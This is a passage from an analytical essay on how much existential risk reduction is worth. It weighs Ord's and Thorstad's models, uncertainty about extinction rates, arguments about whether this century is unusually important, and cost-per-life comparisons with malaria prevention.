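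The guest whose stay depends on a yearly die roll would face a similar pattern of risk if the owner planned to use a six-sided die this year and next, then a hundred-sided one. Skipping this year's roll would add 14 years to the expected stay, instead of the one year it adds when the die never changes, because the guest would face one dangerous roll rather than two before the switch to the safer die.

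Thorstad gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk when the risk is 20% in each dangerous century.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

If the risk stayed at 20% forever, the same cut would be worth 0.1v. With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01%, it is worth 160v, which is 1,600 times as much, and growth in value would raise this further. (Thorstad's text gives the 160-century figure for a later risk of 0.1%, but his table and formula give it for 0.01%.)

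The work is therefore worth a great deal only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Every extra dangerous century lowers the chance of reaching safety by a fifth, so about ten more cancel out a tenfold fall in the later risk. The Global Priorities Institute's summary describes the hypothesis as fewer than 50 dangerous centuries followed by a risk below 1% per century. A scenario can meet both limits without giving the work astronomical value. With 20 dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01%, the 10% cut is worth only 3v.

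Thorstad illustrates why the length of the time of perils matters with two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this danger only for a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life. She has a 64% chance of surviving the weekend, so it makes sense for her to spend heavily on staying alive. The other faces it for a year and has almost no chance of surviving, whatever he does this weekend. He would do better to spend his money on enjoying the time he has left. Thorstad thinks a long time of perils would put humanity closer to the second person's position.

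### When does a higher risk stop helping the case?

Raising r makes it more likely that this century's danger would be fatal, but it also makes it less likely that humanity will survive the other dangerous centuries. The gain from reaching safety depends on r through r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹, and the derivative of this expression is

(1 − r)ᴺ⁻²·(1 − N·r)

The gain from the work rises with the risk per century, r, until r = 1/N, where N is the number of centuries the danger lasts, and then falls. The gain is therefore largest at a risk of 50% per century if the danger lasts two centuries, and at 2% if it lasts fifty. The table shows the value of a 10% cut when the later risk is 0.01%.

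| Risk in each dangerous century | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0v | 1.0v | 1.0v | 1.0v | 1.0v |
| 1% | 10v | 9.9v | 9.6v | 9.1v | 6.2v |
| 5% | 50v | 48v | 41v | 32v | 4.1v |
| 20% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 27v | 0.1v |
| 50% | 500v | 250v | 31v | 1.1v | 0.1v |

If the danger will pass quickly, Ord's allies are right to appeal to a high risk. Raising the estimate above Ord's one in six strengthens the case for existential risk work only if the danger lasts fewer than six centuries. With ten dangerous centuries, the cut is worth more at a risk of 5% than at 20%, and with fifty, it is worth more even at 0.1% than at 20%.

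This peak appears because the risk rises in all the dangerous centuries together. If only this century's risk were higher, the value of the work would keep rising in proportion to that risk. A pessimist should therefore say whether the danger is limited to this century or will continue into later ones.

For someone who puts today's risk at 0.1%, the length of the dangerous period hardly matters, because humanity would have a 95% chance of surviving even fifty such centuries. If the risk will eventually fall to 0.01%, the 10% cut is worth about ten times as much as it would be if the risk stayed at 0.1%. But if the dangerous period is short, the cut is still worth far less than it would be if today's risk were 20%. Ord's original reply to the sceptic, that a low risk does not weaken the case, fails here because it depends on a lower risk today meaning a longer future, and in this model the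 pessimist and the sceptic expect later centuries to be equally safe.

### Rising risk

The formula f·v·(r/q) also covers a risk that rises. If the risk permanently doubles after this century, a temporary reduction is worth half as much as in the constant-risk model. If the risk is 0.1% this century but 20% in every later century, halving this century's risk is worth 0.0025v, the value of three months of human existence. Ord's reply could not persuade sceptics who expect the risk to rise like this.

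A risk that keeps rising is worse still. Suppose it starts at 0.1% and doubles every century until it reaches 100%. It passes 50% in the tenth century, and surviving this century is worth only about 8.4v, compared with 1,000v if the risk had stayed at 0.1%. Removing all of this century's risk is worth 0.0084v, or about ten months. If the risk started at 20% and also doubled every century, removing all of this century's risk would be worth 0.34v. The future is short in both examples, but the work is worth more when today's risk is higher, as Ord said when Wiblin asked him about rising risk.

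Someone who expects the risk to rise still has a reason to care about extinction, but mostly in later centuries. If the risk will rise from 0.1% to 1% per century after this century and stay there, removing all of this century's risk is worth 0.1v, whereas preventing the rise would add about 900 expected centuries, worth 900v.

### Any path of risk

A real civilisation's risk might fall, rise again and then fall further. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, extends Ord's model for Rethink Priorities so that risk and value can follow any path. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the risks in successive periods, and v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on are the values of those periods, the expected value of the future is

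(1 − r₁)v₁ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)v₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)v₃ + …

A project's value is this sum with the project minus the sum without it. The periods can be years, and the project can affect any number of them, so the model works equally well for protection that lasts five years or a century.

In Muñoz Morán's worked example, the risk is 0.22% a year for the next hundred years, which adds up to a 20% chance of extinction. It then falls to 0.01% a year, or about 1% per century, and the world ends after 10,000 years in any case. A project that halves the risk for the first five years raises the expected length of the future from 5,117 years to 5,145, a gain of 28.6 years. If the risk stayed at 0.22% a year forever, the same project would add only about 2.5 years. Even a fairly modest fall in risk can therefore make the work more than ten times as valuable.

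The model also allows for several *great filters*, periods of unusually high risk that humanity must get through. A second filter reduces the value of work that only helps with the first, but doesn't eliminate it, because the value of everything after the second filter is multiplied by the chance of surviving it. With Muñoz Morán's default settings and constant value per year, cutting the risk by 0.01% for five years is worth about 3.2 days with one filter and 2.7 days with two. (He puts the drop in value at about 25%, though these figures differ by only 18%.) If the protection lasts 2,000 years, however, it is worth more with two filters (139 days) than with one (114 days), because it still reduces the risk when the second filter arrives.

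### Why expect the risk to fall?

These calculations assume that the risk will fall, without showing that it will. Thorstad points out that pessimists think the risk is high because people have invented technologies of unprecedented destructive power. Later technologies will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. He considers three reasons the risk might fall: growing wisdom, growing wealth and the settlement of space. He sets aside the argument that advanced AI might end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks.

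Ord told his interviewers that the present period of high risk could last only a handful of centuries, because humanity could not survive many more at this level of risk. If the risk is one in six per century, humanity has a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries. That is a good reason to think the dangerous period will be short, but it could end in extinction, so Ord needs a separate reason to think it will end in safety.

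Ord thinks the risk could fall mainly because people may become wiser. He agrees with Sagan that humanity has become powerful without becoming equally wise, but he sees a decent chance that within a hundred years people will start "getting our act together" and reach *existential security*, a state in which they have brought the risk down and can keep it low. This was hardly possible five centuries ago, when Europeans had only just crossed the Atlantic, but people are now much closer to being able to build global institutions.

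Thorstad replies that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why wisdom should grow so much or how it would lower the risk so far. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, and Thorstad examines both. Some governments already try to represent future people as well as current voters, through special commissioners or citizens' assemblies. But Thorstad doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are.

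As for unity, Thorstad says that many countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a world government would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as those countries' governments do. He concludes that unity could make preventing extinction at most twenty times as important to governments, while the pessimist needs the risk to fall by much more than that. A fall from 20% to 0.01% is a factor of 2,000.

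Thorstad is right that nobody has described how wisdom would bring about such a fall. But his limit of twenty applies to how much governments care about extinction, and the risk need not fall in the same proportion. A world government would have no rival to fight a nuclear war against, so it could remove some dangers even if nobody became more worried about extinction.

### Richer societies may buy more safety

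Poor countries often pollute more as they industrialise, but some economists think they pollute less once they are rich enough. This is because an extra pound of consumption matters less to rich people, and they have more to lose from a ruined environment. Economists call this rise and fall in pollution an *environmental Kuznets curve*.

In 2020, the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner applied this idea to extinction. In his model, some people produce consumption goods, which raise the risk, and others produce safety, which lowers it. As society grows richer, the best policy is to move more people into safety work. Under certain conditions, the risk then falls exponentially towards zero, and humanity has a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

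Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the time of perils, but has several objections. Most pessimists worry about new technology, such as tools for making dangerous pathogens, rather than about consumption. Safety research can also be dangerous, since technology that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth can also deflect one towards it. And governments may not follow the best policy. A commenter on the forum version of Thorstad's paper thought the result depended mainly on the assumptions that safety research lowers the risk exponentially and does so quickly.

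Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the model so that technology raises the risk directly. Let A be the level of technology, which is also the most that people could consume, and let x be the share of this that they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a profitable but dangerous process or paying for pandemic detection. The risk of extinction per year is

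h = k·Aᵅ·xᵝ

Here k, α and β are positive constants, so better technology always makes the world more dangerous if x stays the same. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α. In terms of actual consumption, C = A·x, the risk is k·Cᵝ/Aᵝ⁻ᵅ, which falls as A grows if C stays fixed. People could therefore make the world safer by holding their consumption steady and spending all the gains from new technology on safety.

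A planner balances consumption against survival. At first people are poor, so the planner gives up no consumption for safety and the risk rises. Once people are rich enough, the planner starts giving up some consumption for safety, so consumption grows more slowly than technology.

Whether the risk falls fast enough depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer, which the model represents with a number γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. The risk then eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, as in the earlier example where the risk was 10% divided by the number of the century. This decline is too slow to prevent extinction in the long run. If γ is greater than 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and humanity has a chance of never going extinct from human causes. If γ is below 1, the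 risk settles at a constant level above zero.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ran a simulation with γ at 1.5, technology growing by 2% a year and a present risk of 0.1% a year. The risk peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. By their formula, the risk falls in the long run by only about 0.4% a year, or a third per century. If the risks in all later centuries add up to a finite total, a gradual fall can therefore make the future very long, just as the sudden drop does in Thorstad's model.

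The planner need not care much about the distant future either. The simulation discounts later welfare at 2% a year, so it does not rely on the great patience that Thorstad thinks voters would reject. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the new model is robust to his criticism of the old one.

The new model answers his point about technology, but it still assumes that the planner chooses the best policy. Suppose the planner counted only a twentieth of the loss from extinction, as the government of a country with 5% of the world's people might. With the same parameters, safety spending would begin much later and stay too low, and humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely would fall from 65% to less than 5%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that actual policy may be far from the best. That is a serious weakness in the argument from wealth. But the result also suggests that Thorstad was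 too quick to dismiss unity, because in this model, getting governments to count the full loss would greatly improve humanity's chance of survival.

The argument also affects which projects are worth supporting. Slowing all technological progress keeps humanity in the dangerous period for longer if the danger comes from having certain technologies. If it comes from inventing them, slowing down may only spread the same dangers over more centuries. A project that lowers this century's risk by slowing progress is worth much less than Thorstad's formula suggests, because it also increases N. In the simulation, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that this is not an argument against regulating particular dangerous technologies, since their result depends on people giving up more and more consumption for safety.

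Trammell has since taken a harder line, writing in a 2025 forum thread, *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, that every important argument Thorstad makes against the astronomical value of existential risk work "was refuted pretty unambiguously before it was written". That claim is too strong for the argument from wealth. The 2024 model addresses an objection Thorstad had already made to the 2020 version, and his doubts about government policy and dangerous safety research still stand.

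### Space and the end of invention

Sagan and Elon Musk have both argued that humanity must settle other planets to survive. A catastrophe that destroys one planet may spare the others. If two planets each had an independent 10% risk of being destroyed in a given century, the chance of losing both in that century would be 1%.

Thorstad accepts that settling other planets would reduce the risk from natural disasters, since an asteroid is very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But natural disasters make up less than a thousandth of Ord's total risk, so removing them would hardly change the pessimist's estimate. People could carry an engineered virus to Mars, and a war could spread there. Some writers think settling space would make military conflict more likely. The astronomer Milan Ćirković points out that if humanity spread across many light years, distant settlements might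 have years to prepare for a catastrophe elsewhere. But spreading that far will take many millennia, and at a risk of 20% per century, humanity has only about a 10% chance of surviving one millennium.

The argument from space settlement is stronger for sceptics who think that the risk is low and mostly natural. Settlement could remove most of that risk, and humanity would probably have time to achieve it, since at 0.1% per century it has a 90% chance of surviving for another 10,000 years. These sceptics therefore have more reason than pessimists to expect a safe future in space. That expectation is a reason to value getting through this century more than the constant-risk model implies.

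The risk might also fall because humanity runs out of dangerous things to invent, as it would if Bostrom's urn held a limited number of inventions. If ten dangerous inventions remained, each with a 2% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have an 82% chance of surviving them all. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues similarly that superintelligent AI would be a one-time danger rather than one that returns every century. A one-time danger fits the formula f·v·(r/q) well, since the risk is high now and low afterwards.

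There is little evidence that the urn is nearly empty. Ord suggested plotting the date people discovered each known risk, to see whether new ones were becoming rarer, but he knew of no particular signs that they were. Even if the urn were empty, people would still have to control the dangers they had already drawn from it for as long as they hoped to survive. Nuclear weapons, for example, remain dangerous more than eighty years after their invention.

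## What if nobody knows the true rate?

The calculations so far have treated the risk of extinction as a known number, even where it rises or falls, but nobody knows it. Using a best guess instead can hide large differences in what people believe. Someone who puts the risk at one in six might be fairly sure of that figure, or torn between a very high risk and almost none.

### Two thousand centuries of survival

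Fossils provide the best evidence about natural risks. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use humanity's track record to calculate how likely 200,000 years of survival would have been at different levels of risk. If the chance of natural extinction were one in 14,000 per year, or about 0.7% per century, humanity would have had a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long. At one in 87,000 per year, or just over 0.1% per century, the chance would have been one in ten. They conclude that the natural risk is almost certainly below the first rate and probably below the second. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers the second rate to one in 870,000 per year.

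This evidence might be biased, because only people whose ancestors survived can do the calculation. They would find a long record of survival even if the risk had been high and their ancestors lucky. To test for this bias, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled several ways in which humans might have become capable of science. If this can happen early by chance, then when the risk of extinction is high, most species that do the calculation will be young and find a short record. In that case, a long record is still good evidence of a low risk. In their simplest model, correcting for the bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two.

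The record would be useless only if science always took about 200,000 years to develop. They find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

The same method gives almost no information about risks that people have created recently. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. If they posed a 94% risk of extinction per century, humanity would still have had about a one-in-ten chance of surviving that long, so surviving since 1945 is weak evidence against even a very high risk.

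Some evidence points to a higher risk. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. But nobody knows whether the one-in-a-thousand figure or Kennedy's estimate is right.

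### Guesses about human-made risk

Ord's one-in-six estimate dates from 2020 and rests on his own judgement. He told Wiblin and colleagues that for the least familiar dangers, he averages over a broad range of possible probabilities. He added that a little more evidence could change these estimates the most.

Ord's estimate has changed little since. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he said that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear weapons had risen, while the changes for pandemics and AI had no clear overall direction. He gave no new total because, he explained, he had rounded most of the original figures to the nearest factor of ten and none had changed by that much. In a later podcast, The Generalist's *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, he still put the chance of catastrophe this century at roughly one in six.

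Some critics think such numbers are close to meaningless. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that estimates of existential risk from AI, unlike most forecasts that policymakers see, do not come from a validated method. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that the usual way to test forecasters is to set a deadline and wait, which does not work for forecasts of human extinction. He describes a project that has AI systems forecast disasters of many sizes, since people can check the forecasts of smaller ones. The systems put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%, but the largest disasters they consider would kill about a tenth of the world's population, far short of extinction.

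Even if the critics are right that nobody can estimate the risk well, that doesn't show the risk is low. Ord said in an interview that assuming a tiny probability until someone proves it is higher may help scientists avoid false discoveries, but is not a sensible way to decide what to believe. When the rate is unknown, it is better to consider several possible rates at once.

### Why the lowest rate dominates

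Martin Weitzman studied a similar problem with discount rates. Suppose people will receive £1 million in 200 years, and the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7% a year. At 1%, the money is worth about £137,000 today, and at 7% it is worth £1.33. The average of these two values is about £68,000, but discounting at the average rate of 4% gives only £392. Over long periods, the high rate reduces the value almost to nothing, so nearly all the average comes from the low rate. As the wait gets longer, the effective rate approaches the lowest possible rate.

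Economists have argued about whether to average present values, because Christian Gollier showed in 2004 that averaging future values gives the opposite result. Averaging is easier to justify for extinction, because humanity's chance of surviving for a given time is the average of its chances under each possible rate, weighted by how likely each rate is.

In the interview, Wiblin imagined three equally likely scenarios, in which the risk rises, stays flat or falls. He suggested that the falling-risk scenario would dominate the calculation, because it would contain nearly all the long futures. Ord agreed and gave an example with risks of 50%, 2% and one in a million per century, under which humanity would last an average of two, fifty and a million centuries, respectively.

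If these rates are equally likely, the average risk this century is 17%, close to Ord's one in six. Someone who treated 17% as the known, constant rate would expect humanity to last fewer than six centuries. But the average of the three expected lifespans is about 333,000 centuries, and more than 99.9% of that comes from the one-in-a-million rate.

### Does the same uncertainty apply to this century?

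There is a one-in-three chance that a million centuries are at stake. Whether that makes existential risk work worth a vast amount depends on what people are unsure about.

Suppose the risk is the same in this century and every later one, but nobody knows which of the three rates is correct. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f·v at each rate, so the expected gain is also f·v, however likely each rate is.

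Now suppose people know that this century's risk is 10% and are unsure only about the later risk, q. The gain is then f·v·(0.1/q), which now depends on q.

| Risk in later centuries | Value of surviving this century | Gain if this century has the same risk | Gain if this century's risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2v | f·v | 0.2f·v |
| 2% | 50v | f·v | 5f·v |
| One in a million | 1,000,000v | f·v | 100,000f·v |
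| Average | about 333,000v | f·v | about 33,000f·v |

The average future is equally long in both calculations, but the project is worth 33,000 times as much when this century's risk is separate from later risk. The cancellation depends on how closely present risk predicts later risk. If humanity has a million centuries ahead because the risk is always one in a million per century, there is almost no risk for the project to reduce.

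We can also see this by imagining that the project succeeds. It saves humanity only if humanity was otherwise about to die out, which would be very surprising at a risk of one in a million. If the rate is the same every century and humanity does need rescuing, there is a 96% chance that the rate is 50% and only about one chance in 500,000 that it is one in a million. Once rescued, humanity can therefore expect about 5.8 more centuries, not 333,000. Multiplying 5.8 centuries by the 17% chance that humanity needs rescuing gives one century, as before.

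This century's risk is evidence about later risk, so we can't simply multiply the average risk by the average future. Multiplying 17% by 333,000 centuries gives about 58,000f·v, which is wrong because it treats the two as independent.

However, a small chance that later risk is independent of today's is enough to make the work very valuable. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the same unknown rate applies to every century, but allows a 1% chance that the later rate is independent of the present one and equally likely to be any of the three. The expected gain is then about 580f·v, almost all of it from the possibility that the risk is 50% now and one in a million later. People who distrust small chances of very large gains will object to relying on this, but those who maximise expected value cannot treat the cancellation as even approximately right unless they are almost certain that today's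 risk will continue.

The present risk matters much less for a lasting reduction. Permanently halving a constant but unknown rate doubles the average lifespan, adding 333,000 centuries, compared with 5.8 if the rate were known to be 17%. Uncertainty about a constant rate therefore greatly favours lasting over temporary protection, provided the protection does last and nobody else would have supplied it later.

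### Learning that the risk was low all along

The table shows how quickly survival should lower a forecaster's estimate of a constant but unknown rate, starting with the three rates equally likely.

| Centuries survived from now | Probability that the rate is one in a million | Forecast risk for the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 17% |
| 1 | 40% | 11% |
| 10 | 55% | 0.93% |
| 100 | 88% | 0.23% |
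| 500 | over 99.99% | 0.00018% |

The forecast falls by a factor of almost 100,000, although the risk never changes. A risk of 50% per century would probably have killed everyone within a few centuries, so if humanity survives ten centuries, a forecaster can nearly rule it out.

This looks exactly like a time of perils, but reducing the risk is worth far less. If the actual risk followed the path in the table, removing a fraction f of this century's risk would be worth about 70,000f·v, because the people it saved would go on to enjoy safer centuries. When the forecast falls only because people are learning about a constant rate, the project is still worth f·v, since the people it saves mostly live in dangerous worlds, where later centuries are just as dangerous. A falling forecast therefore isn't enough to show that the work has astronomical value.

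Ord describes both kinds of change in climate risk. Since he wrote *The Precipice*, it has become clear that carbon emissions will be well below the worst projections, partly because people have acted to reduce them. Climate scientists have also narrowed their likely range for the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Cutting emissions made extreme warming less likely, whereas the narrower range showed that it had already been less likely than people feared.

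Sittler overlooks this distinction when he treats another thousand centuries of survival as evidence that people had brought wars and pandemics under control. Survival for that long would also be likely if the risk from them had always been low. To claim that the risk itself will fall, one needs a reason to think that people will act to reduce it, perhaps because they are richer, or that its causes will disappear, perhaps because there are only so many dangerous inventions to make.

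### Could humanity last a billion years?

Even a small chance that later risk will be very low can dominate the calculation, so it matters whether people can reasonably rule that out. Beckstead thinks they can't. He gives humanity at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years because nobody knows how people will prepare for future dangers, though he accepts that any exact figure is arbitrary.

Sittler replies that if Bostrom's urn of inventions is bottomless, even a very low risk per century makes survival for that long almost impossible. A finite urn could still hold many black balls. In Sittler's example, 500 dangerous technologies each carry an independent 1% risk, which leaves humanity less than a 1% chance of surviving them all.

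Sittler's arithmetic is right if the urn is bottomless, but nobody knows whether it is. Suppose someone is 90% sure that it is. They give the other 10% to the possibility that the urn holds only a few dangers, and that humanity has an even chance of surviving them all and being safe afterwards. They should then put the chance of lasting a billion years at about 5%. To get below 1%, they would have to be more than 98% sure that the urn is bottomless. That is a lot of confidence to have in a claim about inventions that nobody has made yet, so Beckstead's claim seems the more reasonable of the two.

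But the value of the work depends on what Beckstead's 1% refers to. If this century's risk is 10%, and humanity would have a 1% chance of lasting a billion years after surviving it, removing a fraction f of the risk is worth at least 10,000f·v. If the 1% is instead the chance that the risk is close to zero in every century, including this one, the same reduction is worth only about f·v. Today's risk is a fairly good guide to later risk if the urn is bottomless, but a very poor one if the urn is nearly empty.

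### Is this century unusual?

A temporary reduction in risk can be worth vastly more than f·v only if there is a reasonable chance that this century is much more dangerous than most later ones. MacAskill doubts that anyone can be confident of living at such an exceptional time. In a 2019 post, he asked more broadly whether this is the most influential time in history. Ord discussed MacAskill's argument with Wiblin and colleagues.

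The debate is about which *prior* to use, meaning the probability to start from before looking at specific evidence. In most of science the choice hardly matters, because enough data eventually brings people with different priors into agreement. But nobody can observe a series of human extinctions, so people with different priors about extinction may never agree.

As Ord explains it, MacAskill's argument starts from a *uniform prior*, which gives every century humanity might last the same chance of being the most important. If there could be a million centuries, this one's chance is one in a million. MacAskill thinks evidence about the present should raise this figure considerably, but he isn't sure by how much, because the evidence is fuzzy and people may be biased towards thinking their own time is special.

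Ord objects to spreading the probability evenly, because some events can happen only once. If humanity goes extinct this century, no later century can be the most important. So even if such an event is equally likely in every century that humanity reaches, it is more likely to happen early than late.

If the chance per century is also unknown, we can base a prior on Laplace's law of succession. The simplest version starts by treating every possible chance from zero to one as equally likely. If the event has not happened in n trials, the chance that it will happen in the next is 1/(n + 2). After 2,000 centuries without extinction, this gives one in 2,002 for the next century. Ord prefers to count people instead of centuries. About 5% of everyone who has ever lived is alive today, so he puts the chance that this is the most important time near one in 20.

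He also thinks the uniform prior would imply almost no chance of extinction this century, whatever weapons people had built. Extinction this century would plausibly make this the most important century, and the prior gives that only a one-in-a-million chance. The figure of a million centuries is itself a guess that depends on how likely extinction is, so the argument assumes a low risk in order to conclude that the risk is low.

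Even a little confidence in Ord's prior can greatly increase the estimated value of reducing extinction risk. Someone who is 90% sure of MacAskill's prior and 10% sure of Ord's should put the chance that this is the most important century at about one in 200. Suppose that if this is the most important century, the risk of extinction is 20% now and one in a million in every later century, and that if it isn't, the risk is the same in every century. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth about 10,000f·v if the chance that this is the most important century is one in 20, about 1,000f·v if it is one in 200, and 1.2f·v if it is one in a million.

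Ord said the best objection to his prior is that it fits the past badly. Someone who applied it at the beginning of human history would have been almost certain, perhaps 99.999%, that the most important time would come long before now. Ord doesn't believe that time has already come, because he thinks humanity could still go extinct soon or achieve something close to the best future open to it. Koehler was less worried by the objection, because early human populations were small and could easily have died out, and because people today can affect only the future. Ord accepted that he could limit his claim to the future, but said he would feel suspicious doing so.

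He suggested instead that early humans had little power to destroy themselves or to shape what came later. The chance of a decisive event would start low, rise as people became more powerful, and then fall, though nobody knows when the peak will come. He worried that this would be rigging the model, whose main virtue had been its simplicity. The change seems reasonable, because nobody could have built a nuclear weapon 50,000 years ago. But once the prior depends on when people became dangerous to themselves, the figure of one in 20 no longer follows from a simple rule. Anyone who thinks this century is exceptional then has to argue from the particular dangers it faces.

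## How does the work compare with other causes?

Supporters of existential risk work make claims of very different strengths about its value. The most modest is that the work is valuable. A stronger claim is that the next pound spent on it does more good than the next pound spent on anything else. Some go further and say that other causes hardly matter by comparison. According to *High risk, low reward*, people often hold that preventing existential catastrophes is astronomically more valuable than tackling poverty, inequality or poor health.

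Someone could think preventing extinction is very valuable and still give to a malaria charity, because they think the charity does more good with each pound.

### Where Ord and Thorstad disagree

Ord and Thorstad agree on the mathematics of the constant-risk model, in which the work can never be worth more than v, the value of a century. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the work comes out as important, but not overwhelmingly so. Thorstad similarly calls the value of a century "Nothing to sneeze at, but hardly astronomical" in a blog version of *High risk, low reward*.

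Ord suspects that the risk will fall, which could make the work worth far more than v, but Thorstad is unconvinced.

Thorstad also suggests in a blog post that both sides may have been making arguments that help their opponents, because a low estimate of the risk greatly increases the value of reducing it. This claim is too strong, since a lower estimate increases that value only under further assumptions, such as that the protection lasts.

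Thorstad accepts that extra spending on preventing existential catastrophes could turn out to be "quite valuable", and he sympathises with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing them. Some of this work may even be cheap enough that its benefits to people alive today justify the expense.

Thorstad's real target is *longtermism*. He quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who define it roughly as the view that in the most important decisions, the best options are near-best for the far future and do much more good there than in the near future. By Thorstad's count, a share r of a project's benefit falls in this century and the rest falls in later ones. Later centuries therefore get four times as much of the benefit as this one if the risk is 20%, and 999 times as much if it is 0.1%. The total is f·v in both cases, so a lower risk moves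 the benefit further into the future without making it larger.

### What would a life cost?

Suppose v is 10 billion lives, which is what a century contains if 10 billion people are alive at any time and each lives for a hundred years. Suppose also that $1 billion would remove 0.1% of this century's risk. The project is then worth 0.001 × 10 billion, or 10 million lives, at a cost of $100 per life, whatever the level of risk.

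GiveWell, which looks for highly cost-effective charities, estimated in 2024 that about $3,000 spent on seasonal malaria medicine in Nigeria could save a life. At that price, $1 billion would save about 333,000 lives. To do as well, the existential risk project would have to remove 0.0033% of this century's risk, which is a thirtieth of the reduction we assumed.

A donor should compare the next grant in each field, not the average one. In 2025, GiveWell generally considered grants that were at least eight times as cost-effective as its benchmark, and it estimated that the money it gave averaged about sixteen times the benchmark. If an average grant saved a life for $3,000, a grant that barely qualified would save one for $6,000. The existential risk project could match the barely qualifying grant by removing 0.0017% of the risk.

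Thorstad gives an example that makes the work look much less attractive, but he doesn't say what the action in it costs. An action that removes a trillionth of this century's risk is worth a trillionth of a century, and he says that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more. With v at 10 billion lives, a trillionth of a century is worth a hundredth of a life. A project that removes 0.1% of the risk for $1 billion removes a trillionth of it per dollar, so Thorstad's action would be equally cost-effective if it cost $1. At $30 it would match the malaria medicine, and at $1,000 it would be a poor use of money.

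The break-even point is the same for a sceptic and a pessimist, but the sceptic has a much smaller chance of making a difference. If the risk of extinction is 20%, as the pessimist believes, removing 0.0033% of it gives a one-in-150,000 chance of preventing extinction. If the risk is 0.1%, as the sceptic believes, removing the same share gives a one-in-30-million chance, so the sceptic needs to be much more willing to accept a small chance of success.

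In this model, existential risk work can easily save lives more cheaply than malaria prevention, but not by an astronomical margin. If removing all of this century's risk cost $1 billion, it would save 10 billion lives at 10 cents each, which is 30,000 times cheaper than the malaria medicine. To be a million times cheaper, the project would have to remove all the risk for $30 million.

More complicated models also allow such comparisons. In Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, the value of reducing the risk is finite in all 20 scenarios, even if the future has no end, though a finite value can still be enormous.

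### How much risk does a billion dollars remove?

The comparison depends on what fraction of the risk each dollar removes. There is very little evidence about that fraction, and most published estimates assume a value for it.

Lewis assumed that spending $1 billion a year would remove 1% of that year's risk. If the risk is the same every year, this is 0.01% of the century's risk, which is worth a million lives, at a cost of $1,000 per life.

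Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion programme would remove 1% of the extinction risk from biological threats. If that reduction were spread evenly over the spending, each $1 billion would remove 0.004% of the biological risk. Ord attributes about a fifth of the total risk to engineered pandemics, so each $1 billion would remove about 0.0008% of the total, at a cost of $12,500 per life saved.

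Greaves and MacAskill's figures look far more favourable. They estimated in 2021 that $100 would save 200 million lives if spent on biosecurity, and 300,000 if spent on detecting asteroids. But they assumed that humanity can expect 10²⁴ future lives. Dividing the biosecurity estimate by that number shows that $1 billion would lower the risk of extinction by only two in a billion. In the constant-risk model, that reduction is worth 20,000 lives if the total risk is 0.1% per century, or $50,000 per life. If the total risk is 20%, it is worth 100 lives, or $10 million per life. The same assumption about how much the spending reduces risk therefore gives anything from two million lives per dollar to one life per $10 million, depending on how long humanity is expected to last.

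The table converts these estimates to the same terms, with v at 10 billion lives and protection that lasts one century at most.

| Estimate | Share of this century's risk that $1 billion removes | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative project | 0.1% | $100 |
| Lewis | 0.01% | $1,000 |
| Break-even with malaria medicine | 0.0033% | $3,000 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, if biological threats are a fifth of the risk | 0.0008% | $12,500 |
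| Greaves and MacAskill on biosecurity, if the total risk is 0.1% | 0.0002% | $50,000 |

The estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, and none comes from measuring how past spending changed the risk of extinction. So nobody can say with confidence whether existential risk work beats malaria prevention in this model.

Governments may not need to settle this question. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley point out that a prominent longtermist argument implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even at extreme cost to the present generation, and that democratic governments cannot base their policies on this. They argue that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on longtermism. Even a 0.1% risk of extinction this century amounts to eight million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive, though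 this argument weakens as the risk falls.

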